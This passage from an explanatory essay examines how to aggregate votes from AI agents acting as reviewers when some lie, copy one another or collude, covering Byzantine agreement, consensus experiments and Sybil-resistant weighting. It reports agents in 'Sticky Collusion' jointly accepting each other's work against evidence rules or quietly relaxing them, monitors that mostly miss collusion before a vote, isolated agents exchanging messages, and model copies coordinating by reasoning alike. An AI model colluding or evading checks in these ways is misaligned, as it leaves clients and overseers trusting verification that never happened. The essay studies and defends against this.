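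The number of rounds needed also varies. Three models took an average of 2.0 rounds to converge on school mathematics problems and 4.1 on competition problems, so a fixed limit will be too long for some problems or too short for others. The paper proposes accepting an answer only after enough agents have supported it for a set number of consecutive rounds.

To show that discussion helps, the paper let a weak model, Llama 3.1 8B, read the answers and reasoning of a stronger one, DeepSeek-R1:

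| Test | Llama's accuracy before | Llama's accuracy after | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 88% | 96% | 17 of 100 |
| Questions from many subjects (MMLU) | 43% | 79% | 64 of 100 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 3% | 54% | 70 of 90 |

DeepSeek-R1, which read Llama's answers in return, changed only one answer in each of the first two tests and ten in the last, and its accuracy never fell. This result favors discussion and shows that copying isn't always harmful. The effect of copying depends largely on whether agents follow the better argument or the majority.

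The paper's guarantees also assume that agents may crash but never lie, and that an agent who reads several answers always produces one at least as good as the best of them. The second assumption failed on the competition problems, where Llama was right only 54% of the time after reading answers from a model that was right 70% of the time. A cascade would easily pass the stability test, because an answer that everybody copies persists from round to round.

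### Byzantine agreement

A liar in a discussion can tell different participants different things. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease analysed this problem in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982). They asked how honest participants could all adopt the same value, and adopt the sender's value whenever the sender is honest. If everyone can send messages to everyone else but messages carry no signatures, f liars require at least

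3f + 1

participants in total. One liar therefore requires four.

Three are not enough. Suppose Ann tells Ben and Carl to record either "pay" or "refund", and the two then compare what she told them. Consider two situations:

- Ann is honest and tells both of them "pay". Carl lies to Ben and claims that she told him "refund".
- Ann is the liar. She tells Ben "pay" and Carl "refund", and Carl reports this honestly to Ben.

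Ben hears the same messages in both situations. He has to record "pay" when Ann is honest, so he also records "pay" when she is lying. Carl can reason the same way about a lying Ben, so he records the "refund" that Ann gave him. So when Ann lies, the two honest participants record different verdicts. More messages don't help, because the liar can keep the story consistent.

With a fourth participant, Dana, the three recipients can tell each other what Ann told them, and each can go with the majority. If Ann is honest and Carl lies, Ben has two reports of "pay" and one of "refund". If Ann lies, the other three are honest and exchange the same three reports, so they all find the same majority.

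Signatures remove the difficulty as long as messages arrive on time. Carl can't forge an order from Ann, and if she signs two different orders, Ben and Carl can show them to each other. If the network can delay messages for an unknown time, the limit of 3f + 1 applies even with signatures, because nobody can tell a silent liar from a slow but honest participant. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* assumes such a network.

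All this ensures that honest participants agree on a value, but that value may still be false. Ten participants can tolerate three liars under the 3f + 1 rule. Suppose all ten vote on the program, the three liars vote for the wrong answer, and the seven honest voters are each right 70% of the time. The honest voters will always agree on the tally, but the right answer will win only 33% of the time and tie another 32%.

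### Whether language models can reach agreement

Under the theorem, a suitable procedure exists, but a group of language models may not find it by talking. In March 2026, Berdoz and colleagues gave each agent a number between 0 and 50 and gave the group up to 50 rounds to settle on one of the starting numbers. The agents stopped when two thirds of them voted to stop. Only 41.6% of the 600 runs without liars ended in a valid agreement. Groups based on Qwen3-14B succeeded 67.4% of the time, while those based on the smaller Qwen3-8B succeeded 15.8% of the time. The success rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with 16.

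Warning agents about possible liars made agreement less likely even when every agent was honest. Qwen3-14B groups agreed 75.4% of the time when their instructions didn't mention liars and 59.1% when the instructions warned that there might be some. Adding between one and four real liars to eight honest agents lowered success further. Most failed groups ran out of time, and very few settled on a number that no honest agent had proposed. These liars had to send everyone the same message, so they were weaker than the liar in the three-participant example.

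Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a smaller effect in *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems*. Groups of GPT-4o agents had ten rounds to meet at one position on a line. They succeeded in 95% of runs without an attacker, 86% with one insider instructed to prevent agreement, and 83% with one trained to prevent it. With 500 runs per condition, the drop from 95% is clear, but the difference between the two attackers could be due to chance. In one mix of agent personalities, groups with an attacker agreed more often than groups without one.

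In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) had 15 honest agents, based on the small language model Llama 3.2 3B, try to agree on a number in groups that also contained liars. Groups often failed even when there were few enough liars for agreement to be possible. Anand and Pappas then added an older remedy, using ordinary software to remove the highest and lowest proposals before each agent saw them, as many from each end as there were liars. Agreement rose to nearly 100%. It was 100% when the software was set for six liars and there were actually four, two or none, though each case had only ten runs.

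The liars in this test pushed towards the extremes, where the filter removes proposals. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that proposals inside the honest range could evade it. The filter also doesn't help with a yes-or-no question. If seven reviewers approve and four reject, removing two votes from each side leaves five to two, and approval still wins.

*Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* looked for a similar filter for written explanations. Its attackers voted with the honest agents but gave corrupted reasons. A language model trained to compare meanings caught at most 8% of these attacks while wrongly flagging 5% of honest explanations. It missed the rest because the honest explanations differed more from one another than the attacks differed from them. A simple comparison of wording caught between 38% and 80%. Agents can therefore agree on a verdict for incompatible or false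 reasons, and it is hard to detect those reasons by looking for the explanation that differs most from the others.

These experiments used small or older models, so the success rates probably understate what current models could do. But a panel that judges the shipping program doesn't need its members to negotiate a number. Each reviewer can submit a vote, and a contract can count the votes without error. Using language models to judge and conventional software to reach agreement avoids most of the failures these experiments found.

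### Weighting answers by confidence

By contrast, *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that its protocol, CP-WBFT, reached 100% accuracy when six of seven agents were malicious. The classical limit for seven participants is two malicious ones.

In CP-WBFT, each agent gives an answer with a confidence between 0 and 1. Each agent first adopts a neighbour's answer if that answer has a higher confidence than its own, and the group then picks the answer with the highest average confidence. In one version, the agents report how confident they are. In the other, a classifier that Zheng and colleagues trained to recognise correct answers estimates confidence from a model's internal activity while it answers.

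The "malicious" agents were weaker models, not deceptive ones. In the version where agents state their confidence, the honest agent was GPT-4o-mini and the other six were GPT-3.5-turbo. Each test had ten questions, chosen because strong models got them right and weak ones tended to get them wrong. When every agent could talk to every other, the seven agents still averaged 70% accuracy on the mathematics questions before any discussion, so the six "malicious" agents must have averaged at least 65%.

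The 100% result comes from the version that reads the models' internal activity. In that test, the honest agent was right and the others wrong on every question, and the classifier told them apart. This is evidence that a system can sometimes recognise a competent model among weaker ones, but the method needs access to each model's internals, which a hostile operator could refuse or fake. When Zheng and colleagues instead asked the agents for their confidence, accuracy on a test of safety judgements was only 30% in the fully connected group.

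*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) objects that CP-WBFT relies on dishonest agents to report their confidence honestly. For example, if six honest agents give the right answer with confidence 0.9 and one liar gives a wrong answer with confidence 1, the wrong answer wins because its average confidence is higher. The protocol therefore can't tolerate even one liar who exaggerates its confidence, so the experiment doesn't show that language models can exceed the classical limit.

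### AI voters who agree to cooperate

The liars described so far wanted to disrupt the group. AI voters could also end up voting together in four ways: they may agree to do so, favour work by copies of themselves or by related models, reason their way to the same choice without communicating, or be misled by the same submission.

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) studied agreements between agents that check each other's work. Two agents each examined a short program and sent the other their evidence through a channel that held only a few hundred characters. The rules allowed an agent to accept the other's work only after seeing the complete record of its checks. That record was always too long for the channel, so the rules always required rejection. But agents earned points for correct verdicts, and accepting usually earned more points than rejecting. Cahyono counted a round as collusive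 when both agents accepted. Shi and colleagues, who designed the task, had found such collusion in 94% of runs across ten models. Some pairs openly agreed to collude, while in others one agent quietly relaxed the rule.

Cahyono took 15 pairs from each of three newer models after they had begun to collude, and then changed the conditions. The table shows how often both agents still accepted:

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
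|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Rewards stop, and the agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| A penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Rewards stop, and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Replacing one of the two agents stopped the collusion only while there was no reward. With a reward, the remaining agent and its replacement often began to collude within five rounds, even when the replacement was a different model. An operator who discovers such a pair should therefore erase the agents' memory instead of only changing the payments.

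"Collusion" here means that the agents broke a rule about evidence, not that they conspired to approve bad work. When Cahyono enlarged the channel so that it could carry complete records, colluding agents accepted deliberately faulty work in only two of 135 cases. They seem to have learned that a summary was good enough. Even so, a client whose reviewers accept one another's summaries is paying for checks that nobody has verified.

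Collusion is hard to detect before it affects a verdict. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) tested monitors on committees in which some agents had agreed to vote for a chosen target. Given one colluding committee and one honest one, a language-model monitor rated the colluding one more suspicious 97% of the time if it could see the votes, but only 67% of the time if it had to judge before the vote. Random guessing would score 50%. At a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of honest committees, one such monitor caught 25% of collusion attempts before the vote and another caught 10%.

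The high score after the vote is also less impressive than it looks, because a rule using only the votes scored 99% by flagging every committee in which anyone voted for the target. A client can't apply that rule, because clients don't know in advance which answer the colluders want.

### Favouring copies and relatives

An AI reviewer may be too lenient towards work by its own model or another from the same family, even without any agreement between them. Measurements of this bias vary widely. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, that two older Claude models showed almost no such bias, and that Llama 3 8B underrated its own. In *UDA* (2025), judges' ratings of their own answers differed from other judges' ratings of them by between −38% and +90% on one set of questions.

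Bias towards models from the same family is usually smaller. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested three judges on the output of a smaller model from each judge's own family. Gemma preferred that output 3.8 percentage points more often than other judges did, Llama 2.6 points more often, and Qwen 2.8 points less often. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested models that handle images as well as text, found that every judge favoured its own output. It also found a preference for related models in nine of 12 pairings of Qwen-based models, so even the direction of the effect within one family depends on the test.

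A judge may prefer work from its own model family because that work is better, so a fair measurement has to control for quality. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews several attempts to do this, and some still find a bias after the correction. It also cites work that links the bias to how predictable a judge finds a text. If that is the cause, removing the author's name won't help, because the judge is responding to a familiar style.

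Even a small bias can affect a verdict if several voters share it. Suppose an AI agent wrote the faulty shipping program, and five reviewers each normally have a 20% chance of approving it. The majority then approves it 5.8% of the time. If three of the five are relatives of the author and have a 25% chance of approving it instead, this rises to 8.3%. The size of the bias here is an assumption, because the measurements above come mostly from ratings and comparisons of responses and don't show how often a judge would pass a relative's program that fails its specification.

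### Reasoning alike without contact

A designer can try to prevent agreements by keeping the voters apart, but isolation can fail. In July 2026, supposedly isolated AI agents exchanged messages during an OpenAI evaluation. Even complete isolation wouldn't stop copies of one model from coordinating by reasoning alike. A copy rewarded for matching the majority may work out that most programs pass, that the other voters will notice this too, and that "correct" is therefore the safest vote. If the other four reviewers are copies, they are likely to reach the same conclusion without exchanging any messages that a monitor could find.

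The evidence for this route is indirect. Cahyono cites an experiment in which models from the same family converged on the same choice more often when they couldn't communicate, and studies in which pricing programs, some of them based on language models, learned to keep prices high without exchanging messages. Those programs could respond to one another's prices over many rounds, which isn't possible for a panel that votes once. Li and Hai found that repeated samples from one model make almost the same errors, which shows how alike copies are, but not that they take one another into account. One could test that by giving copies the same faulty program and telling only some of them that the other voters are copies too. If the copies that were told approved it more often than the rest, they would be coordinating and not just making the same mistake.

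### One submission that misleads every copy

Coordination can also come from the work under review. Suppose a misleading test report has a 10% chance of persuading any given model that the shipping program is correct. It would persuade a majority of five different models less than 1% of the time if they respond independently, but it would persuade all five 10% of the time if they are copies that always respond alike. A programmer with access to the same model may know in advance how the copies will vote.

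Judges that aren't copies of one another can also make the same mistake. All nine judges in Kohli's panel sometimes erred on the same item, although nobody had designed those items to mislead them. We can't tell from these errors how often a deliberate attempt would succeed, because an attacker can choose what to submit.

If models discuss a misleading submission before they vote, those it misleads could sway others that would have resisted it on their own. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* cites work in which prompt injection (text that causes a model to follow an outsider's instructions) spread from one connected agent to another. Sealed votes would stop a misled reviewer from influencing the others, but they can't protect five copies of the same model that have all read the same report.

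## Giving less weight to votes that are not independent

If five copies of a model approve the shipping program after reading the same misleading report, the client would like to count them as one vote. But the votes may not contain enough information to identify the copies.

Suppose good and faulty programs are equally common, and two reviewers who are each right 80% of the time both report a fault. If they worked independently, the odds that the program is faulty are 4 × 4, or 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. If one copied the other, the odds are only 4 to 1, or 80%, even though the client receives the same two reports.

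Knowing how often reviewers copy one another makes an estimate right only on average. If one reviewer copies the other in half of all pairs, the right estimate after two such reports is 86%, which is too high when one report is a copy and too low when the two are independent. If an attacker adds more copies, 86% becomes too high on average as well.

### Reports that add no information

In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Marc Bara calls a report an epistemic Sybil if somebody who already has the other reports learns nothing more about the truth from it. In symbols,

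I(Θ; Z | R) = 0,

where Θ (theta) is the truth, R is the set of reports already counted and Z is the new report. The quantity I, called conditional mutual information, measures how much Z reduces uncertainty about Θ for somebody who already has R.

An epistemic Sybil can be an honest person using her own identity. For example, a reviewer who rewrites a colleague's findings in her own words adds no new evidence. One party with two accounts does add evidence if each account reports a different genuine test. Identity checks therefore can't settle which reports to discount.

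An ideal rule would ignore every epistemic Sybil and give full weight to independent confirmation. Bara proves that no rule based on the reports alone can always do both. Like the example above, the proof uses two situations that produce identical reports but require different answers, so any fixed answer is wrong in at least one. With reviewers who are right 80% of the time, the best compromise is 87%, which is about seven percentage points off in both cases. The limit holds even if the client knows exactly how competent the reviewers are. Similar reports may still be evidence of copying, but that evidence will sometimes be misleading.

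Counting all reports about one document as a single report would also be a mistake, because a second reader may notice something the first one missed. But the readers can't extract more information about the truth than the document contains.

### How much one source can yield

Bara works out this limit for reports that estimate a number. Suppose a document's figure differs from the truth by an error with variance σ², and each reader adds an independent error with variance ν². The average of m readers then has an error variance of

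σ² + ν²/m.

As with the shared test report earlier, extra readers average out only their own errors. Copies of one model also tend to misread a document in the same way. If γ (gamma) is the correlation between their reading errors, the variance becomes

σ² + γν² + (1 − γ)ν²/m,

which never falls below σ² + γν².

To test this, Bara made more than 20,000 calls to a small language model. The model read invented memos about companies' quarterly revenue and had to work out each total from three figures. A simple rule then combined the reports as if they were independent and gave a range that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time. The range contained it 94.0% of the time with one report, but only 26.3% of the time with 32 reports on the same memo. Adding reports kept narrowing the range but hardly improved the estimate. True revenues averaged about 500, and the typical error fell only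 from 96 with one report to 87 with 32. If the reading errors had been independent, it would have fallen to about 52.

The range contained the true revenue 40.0% of the time with 16 reports on one memo, and 92.7% of the time when each of the 16 reports came from a different memo, so the number of reports alone did not cause the low rate.

A rule that accounted for shared memos did much better, with coverage between 85% and 94% for one to 32 reports. It still treated reading errors as independent, whereas Bara estimated their correlation at 0.72 from a separate set of memos. Including that correlation brought coverage to between 94% and 95%. Bara decided to test this correction after seeing the simpler one fall short, so it needs confirmation on other tasks and models.

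### Discounting votes that share a source

Wu (2026), in *Split the Labor*, proposes sorting sources into blocks that share an origin, such as the same author or document. In a block of m votes, each vote's log-odds weight is multiplied by

κ = 1/(1 + ρ(m − 1)),

where ρ is the average correlation between votes in the block, given the correct answer. This is the formula for the effective number of votes, applied to one block at a time.

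Suppose four reviewers approve the shipping program after reading the same test report, and a fifth tests it separately and finds a fault. Each reviewer is right 80% of the time. If their votes were independent, the odds would be 4³, or 64 to 1, in favour of the program. If the correlation ρ among the four approvals is 0.5, each has a weight κ of 0.4, so together they count as 1.6 votes and the odds fall to 2.3 to 1. If ρ is 1, the four approvals count as one vote and the odds are even.

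The discount can therefore change how sure the client should be, and sometimes which side wins. But if all the voters are equally competent and belong to one block, the discount shrinks every vote by the same factor, and the side with more votes still wins.

Bara shows that the formula is exact for normally distributed estimates with equal variances and equal correlations. It can be far off for yes-or-no votes. In the earlier example, every reviewer relies on the same test report, which is misleading for one program in ten, and each reviewer interprets it correctly 80% of the time. If 11 reviewers all approve, treating them as independent gives odds of about 99,000 to 1 that the program is good. The discount reduces this to 73 to 1, but the correct odds are 9 to 1, the same as the odds that the test report is right. Wu presents the discount as an approximation and has not estimated ρ or tested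 the rule for forming blocks.

An attacker can avoid the discount by making each account appear to use a different source. The client then needs to find the blocks without relying on the voters' cooperation.

### Discounting votes that look alike

One option is to compare the reports. Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, developed a method for news feeds, where a campaign can post thousands of variants of one message. It needs a measure of distance between posts, and works as follows:

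1. Choose a distance r and link every pair of posts that are no further apart than r.
2. Put posts with exactly the same links, counting each post as linked to itself, into one class.
3. Give every class the same total weight and divide it equally among its members.
4. Repeat for all distances up to a limit α (alpha) and average the weights.

The averaging avoids a sharp line between copies and originals. Suppose a feed has two honest posts and three variants from an attacker. The variants are within 0.2 units of one another, the honest posts are more than 5 units from each other and from the variants, and α is 5. With equal weights, the attacker has 60% of the feed. Under this method, the variants form a single class at every distance from 0.2 to 5, so their share is about a third. Even a thousand variants this close together could get at most 36%.

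But if the attacker writes three posts that are more than 5 units apart, they count separately and the share returns to 60%. Berriaud and colleagues acknowledge this attack, but suggest that variants that differ too much may no longer reinforce the same claim, which would limit the damage in a news feed. That argument doesn't apply to a voting panel, where an approval counts regardless of the reason given.

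Giving less weight to similar votes can also penalize people who agree independently. In a small simulation by Berriaud and colleagues, an attacker added 20 variants of a message to a feed of 26 posts. The method cut the campaign's share of the feed from nearly half to about that of a few independent posts, but it also reduced the weight of six similar posts from genuine, separate users.

On a panel, this could reverse a correct verdict. Suppose four honest reviewers find the fault in cross-border orders and describe it in similar words, while three false accounts approve the program for three unrelated reasons. The panel rejects the program four to three by head count. But if the rule treats the four similar reports as one class and each approval as a separate class, approval wins with three quarters of the weight. Rewarding variety can favour liars, because honest reviewers who find the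 same fault will often describe it in the same way, while liars can invent many different excuses. Comparing only the verdicts is no better, because all approvals would form one class and all rejections another. The two sides would then tie whatever the head count, as under the false-name-proof rule discussed earlier.

Bara tested a simpler method that groups reports with similar explanations and counts each group as one report. Each set of four reports was based on either one memo or four. Bara then replaced the explanations with stock text, worded either similarly or differently, without changing the estimates. Different wording increased the number of groups by 1.425 on average. Using four memos instead of one increased it by only 0.040, which could be due to chance.

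Changing the similarity cut-off didn't solve the problem. At every cut-off, the method either merged at least 84.6% of similarly worded pairs from different memos or separated at least 84.6% of differently worded pairs from the same memo. The stock text contained no trace of the memo, so no method that used only the explanations could have passed the test. The test shows that disguised explanations easily defeat this approach, but it doesn't measure how often the method would make mistakes on ordinary reports.

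### Discounting voters who have agreed before

A voter's record is harder to disguise than a single report. Yusuf (2026), in *Coordination Collapse and the Optimality of Silence*, a proposal on the Ethereum research forum, would use such records to weight validators, whose votes keep Ethereum's ledger. Each validator's weight would be proportional to

stake × (1 − correlation with the average validator's behaviour).

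Behaviour here includes the timing of votes and patterns of missed rounds. Yusuf calculates that the weight of the three largest operators would fall from 57.2% to 15.7%, and reports simulations in which a perfectly coordinated attack never succeeds. These figures are his own, and some contradict the formula. With the stakes and correlations he lists, the formula gives small independent validators a combined weight 3.4 times that of Lido, the largest operator, but his table gives them 6.9 times.

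A more basic problem is that the formula compares each voter with the average rather than with the other members of a bloc. Suppose 70 honest voters are right about every program in a series, and a bloc of 30 with equal stakes is always wrong. The average follows the honest majority, so each honest voter has a correlation of 1 with it and a weight of zero. Each member of the bloc has a correlation of −1 and therefore counts double, so the bloc decides every verdict.

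Yusuf calls honest voters' loss of weight the most serious objection. He proposes removing the behaviour that honest voters share before measuring correlation, and describes this as a heuristic. But someone must then decide which behaviour is honest, which is what the vote was supposed to settle in a dispute over the facts.

An attacker can also make its accounts behave differently from one another for months and then vote together once. Yusuf thinks measuring behaviour over 28 days would limit this, but has no proof. A long record may even make the attack easier, because one coordinated vote barely changes the record and the escrow is gone before the weights adjust.

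Other Ethereum proposals are based on joint failures instead of joint behaviour. *Supporting decentralized staking through more anti-correlation incentives* suggests larger penalties for validators that fail at the same time as many others. The reasoning is that a large operator that splits its stake among several accounts still tends to make the same mistakes in all of them. In the draft standard *EIP-7716*, dapplion, Wahrstätter and colleagues (2024) apply this to validators that go offline, with a higher penalty when more stake than usual is offline at once.

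Honest voters who agree lose nothing under such a rule. But while anyone can see that a validator is offline, the client can't tell which reviewers are wrong about the shipping program.

### Looking for shared mistakes

Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared correct answers. Suppose two reviewers are each right 80% of the time on questions with ten possible wrong answers. If they work independently, they choose the same wrong answer with probability 0.2 × 0.2/10, or 0.004. If one copies 80% of the other's answers, the probability is 0.161, so each shared mistake multiplies the odds of copying by 40. A shared correct answer multiplies them by only 1.2. On yes-or-no questions, a shared mistake multiplies them by 4.2.

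Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, use this calculation to find copying between websites. They then weight each vote by the probability that it is independent of the votes already counted. If a site is 90% likely to be a copier, and copiers take 80% of their answers from elsewhere, its vote counts as 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.28.

They tested the method on lists of authors from 877 online bookshops, checking the results against the covers of 100 books. A plain vote was right for 71% of the books. Discounting copies raised this to 83%, and also accounting for each shop's accuracy and similar spellings raised it to 89%. A vote among the ten shops that others copied most was right only 58% of the time. This is good evidence that discounting can improve a verdict, although the bookshops probably weren't trying to hide their copying from this kind of analysis.

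Finding shared mistakes requires knowing the right answers, and Dong and colleagues estimate those from the same votes. In their example, five databases list the employers of five researchers. The first is correct about all five, the second about three and the third about two, and the other two databases copied from the third. A majority vote of all five databases is wrong about three researchers. If the client treated those verdicts as true, the third database and its two copiers would appear to share correct answers, while the two better databases would appear to share two mistakes. The method would then flag the wrong databases for copying. To reduce this risk, Dong and colleagues look for copying from the first round, before repeated answers are accepted as true. An attacker with enough accounts could still outvote the others in that round, so known answers from outside the vote are much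 safer.

Copying from a good source leaves few mistakes to find, as *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out. If both reviewers in the calculation above were right 99% of the time, a shared correct answer would change the odds of copying by less than 1%. *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (2015) describes a group of stock-market websites that all took their data, which was 92% accurate, from one company. Such copying does little harm until the source makes a mistake, which every copier then repeats. An attacker could exploit this by giving correct answers from many accounts until a valuable question comes up.

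Questions with known answers can also be used to measure which AI judges err together, whether or not any of them copied. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* uses these measurements to rank a panel's decisions and keep only the most reliable ones. A decision ranks lower if the judges who support it tend to make the same mistakes. This works well when most judges on the panel share blind spots. When a smaller group shares them, it works better to rank decisions by their support outside that group. None of the fixed rules tested was best in both cases. The paper also describes a program trained to choose a rule using 100 labelled examples from each new set of questions. The program chose plain majority voting on all eight sets of factual claims.

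A discount for correlated errors can also give too much weight to bad judges, because a judge who tosses a coin makes errors that are independent of everyone else's. In the same paper, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were worth only 1.4 independent votes on one test, but their majority was right 93.3% of the time. Adding three Gemini models and five small open-weight ones raised the effective number of votes to 3.8 but lowered the majority's accuracy to 91.5%. On another test the larger panel was more accurate, at 71.3% against 68.0%. Any discount for dependence therefore has to be combined with a measure of accuracy.

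Even good weights can't replace missing evidence. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli found that established weighting methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and a simulated independent one, even with access to the correct answers. Those methods corrected for accuracy but not correlation, so this result doesn't directly test the discounts described here. Kohli also cites CARE, which models correlations between judges and reduced errors by up to 25%.

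### What provenance records can certify

A more direct approach is to keep a provenance record for each report, listing the documents, data and earlier reports that went into it. The client could then see that four reviewers relied on the same test report and put those reviewers in one block. If a record shows that a report drew only on reports already counted, and on no other information about the program, the client can ignore that report.

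The record doesn't show how strongly a shared source correlates the votes. In Bara's experiment, knowing which reports shared a memo did not fully correct the overconfidence, because the model also made similar reading errors. The client has to estimate that correlation separately.

Reports with no recorded source in common may still be dependent. Two reviewers may run separate tests with orders from the same generator, which never produces a cross-border order, so both tests miss that case. An AI reviewer also uses knowledge from its training, which no list of documents captures. Even a model asked only to paraphrase a report may correct it from memory or introduce a mistake that other copies of the model would also make. Bara used invented companies so that the model couldn't already know the answers.

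Voters also have a reason to falsify the record. If ρ is close to 1, four accounts that used the same test report count as about one vote if they admit it, but as four if they claim separate sources. Bara leaves open how to make honest disclosure worthwhile. Instead of asking reviewers what they used, a platform could log which files each one opens, but the log would miss anything they exchange elsewhere.

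Some reviewers may have good reasons to keep their sources private. Bara suggests that cryptographic proofs could show that two reports have no recorded sources in common without revealing them. Such a proof would be only as reliable as the records it is based on.

An accurate record can also lead back to worthless evidence. The programmer could run 41 rigged tests of the shipping program, sign each result and give a different one to each of 41 accounts. Every entry would be authentic and no two accounts would share a document, but all the votes would serve the programmer. Bara acknowledges that sources are open to Sybil attacks unless something authenticates them or makes them costly to create. The client would still have to find out whether the tests were genuine.

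## Checking the vote against something outside it

All the weights, discounts and payments described so far rely on votes or on what voters disclose about themselves, so a large enough bloc can distort them. A client who can learn the truth about even a few programs in some other way can test the voters against it.

### Questions with known answers

The client can mix in programs whose quality it already knows and check how reviewers vote on them. Suppose each reviewer unknowingly judges 20 such programs and must get at least 15 right to stay on the panel. Someone who votes by coin toss passes 2% of the time, but a good reviewer, who is right 80% of the time, passes only 80% of the time, so the test also removes one good reviewer in five. With 50 planted programs and a pass mark of 33, coin-tossers still pass 2% of the time and good reviewers pass 99% of the time, but the client pays each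 reviewer for 50 reviews of programs whose quality it already knew.

Planted programs are better at exposing lazy voters than bribed voters, because anyone who receives a bribe can infer that the program is real unless the platform also sends out fake bribes. To catch bribed votes, an expert the client trusts has to re-examine some of the real programs after the vote.

Let c be the probability that the expert exposes a false vote, D the penalty for it and g the bribe. A reviewer who keeps the bribe either way gains g and loses cD on average, so the false vote doesn't pay if

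c > g/D.

If exposure costs her the bribe as well, the condition is c > g/(g + D).

A programmer who wants to bribe three of five reviewers can offer each of them up to $333 from the $1,000 in escrow. With a $1,000 penalty, the expert must expose a third of false votes to deter them, or a quarter if exposed reviewers lose the bribe. An expert who spots 90% of faults would have to re-examine 37% of programs to expose a third of the false votes. With a $100 penalty, even certain exposure wouldn't deter a reviewer who keeps the bribe.

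Reviewers also pay this penalty for honest mistakes. A reviewer who errs on 20% of programs loses an average of 0.2 × cD per program. Deterring the bribe requires cD to be at least $333, so the average loss is at least $67, whether the client chooses frequent checks or large penalties. Honest reviewers will leave unless their fees cover this loss, which adds at least $333 per program for five reviewers. If they erred on only 2% of programs, each would lose about $7 per program. Penalties large enough to stop a bribe therefore suit questions that careful voters almost never get wrong.

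### Reputation that voters earn and spend

A mechanism can also use past results to set the weight of later votes. Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, proposes such a system for AI agents that maintain a shared knowledge base. Each agent has a reputation score of

α/(α + β),

where α and β both start at 1. Each good outcome adds to α, and each bad one adds to β. An agent's voting weight combines this score with a second one that depends on how much trusted agents trust it.

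Johnson simulated 100 agents with seven kinds of behaviour and measured precision, the share of accepted entries that deserved acceptance. Under moderate adversity, the protocol reached 82.6% and a plain majority vote 79.1%. Under heavier adversity, the figures were 80.7% and 74.0%. Reputation weights added 3.2 percentage points in the first case and 6.9 in the second. Hiding votes until the end added more, between 8.2 and 8.6 points. Under benign conditions, the protocol was slightly less precise than a majority vote.

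However, agents in this protocol earn reputation partly by voting with the final decision. A bloc that wins a false verdict gains reputation while the honest minority loses some, which makes the next false verdict easier to win. Johnson leaves an analysis of deliberate attacks to later work. Basing reputation on questions with known answers instead would remove this circularity.

An attacker could still build up a good record and then use it to cast a false vote on one valuable question. An account that gets 98 known answers right has a score of 99/100. Under the log-odds rule for accuracy weights, it outweighs three reviewers combined who are each right 80% of the time. If it then casts one false vote and the expert exposes it, its score falls only to 99/101, or 98%. Johnson's weights rise more slowly with accuracy, which limits the power of a single account but also makes less use of real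 experts. The protocol discounts old evidence over time, but it shrinks α and β by the same factor, so an account that stops voting keeps its score.

A stronger response is to cancel a reviewer's whole record after one proven false vote. Suppose a good record earns her an extra $5 per program, and she values each future program 1% less than the one before. The record is then worth about $500 to her, so losing it works like a $500 penalty. A client could let reviewers decide only programs whose escrow is small compared with the value of their records. Somebody must still prove that the vote was false, and a reviewer who plans to leave anyway has little to lose.

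### Disputes that come down to one step

For some questions, a referee can find out who is right without redoing all the work. Suppose two companies run the same long computation on the same data and report different results. Since they began in the same state and ended in different ones, their computations must have first diverged at some step. The referee asks both for a hash of their state at the halfway point. If the hashes match, the computations diverged in the second half, and if not, in the first. The referee keeps halving the disputed part, which takes about 20 rounds for a million steps, and then carries out the one remaining step to see who got it wrong.

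Truebit, a protocol proposed for Ethereum in 2017, uses this procedure with a smart contract as the referee. A solver posts a result and a deposit, and anyone may challenge the result. The underlying idea is that a weak verifier hears from several stronger parties, one of whom is honest. *Refereed Learning* (2025) traces this idea to work by Feige and colleagues.

One honest participant is enough for the referee to find the correct result, however many others repeat a false one. If each of five companies is dishonest with probability 0.4, independently of the rest, the honest ones form a majority 68% of the time, but at least one is honest 99% of the time. An attacker gains nothing by having Sybil identities repeat a false result, because the referee treats everyone who reports the same result as one side. The attacker can still cause delay by having them report many different false results,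 each of which the referee has to reject.

In *Verde*, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to training and running neural networks. Most of them work for Gensyn, which is developing a network for this kind of computing. In their protocol, the companies that train a model save its state at intervals, and the referee compares hashes to find the first interval that ends differently. Both companies rerun that interval with more closely spaced hashes until they have narrowed the dispute to a single training step. The referee then compares hashes for the operations within that step, such as matrix multiplications, and redoes the first disputed one. This takes about a hundredth of the computing needed to run the model.

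With 20 saved states at each stage, the companies have to repeat less than 6% of the training. With 100, they repeat about 1%, but the storage needed for a model with eight billion parameters rises from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes.

The method also works only if honest companies get results that are identical to the last bit. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition matters. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out very slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3), and different chips may add in different orders. Arun and colleagues wrote software that makes every chip use the same order, but a small Llama model takes about 60% longer with it. Since two companies must do the work, the total is roughly three times the computing time of an ordinary run. A cryptographic proof that the computation was correct would take at least 10,000 times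 as much computing as the computation itself.

If every company reports the same false result, no dispute arises and the client accepts it. So someone independent has to keep checking, which brings back the verifier's dilemma. Truebit addresses this by planting errors and paying a large prize to whoever catches them.

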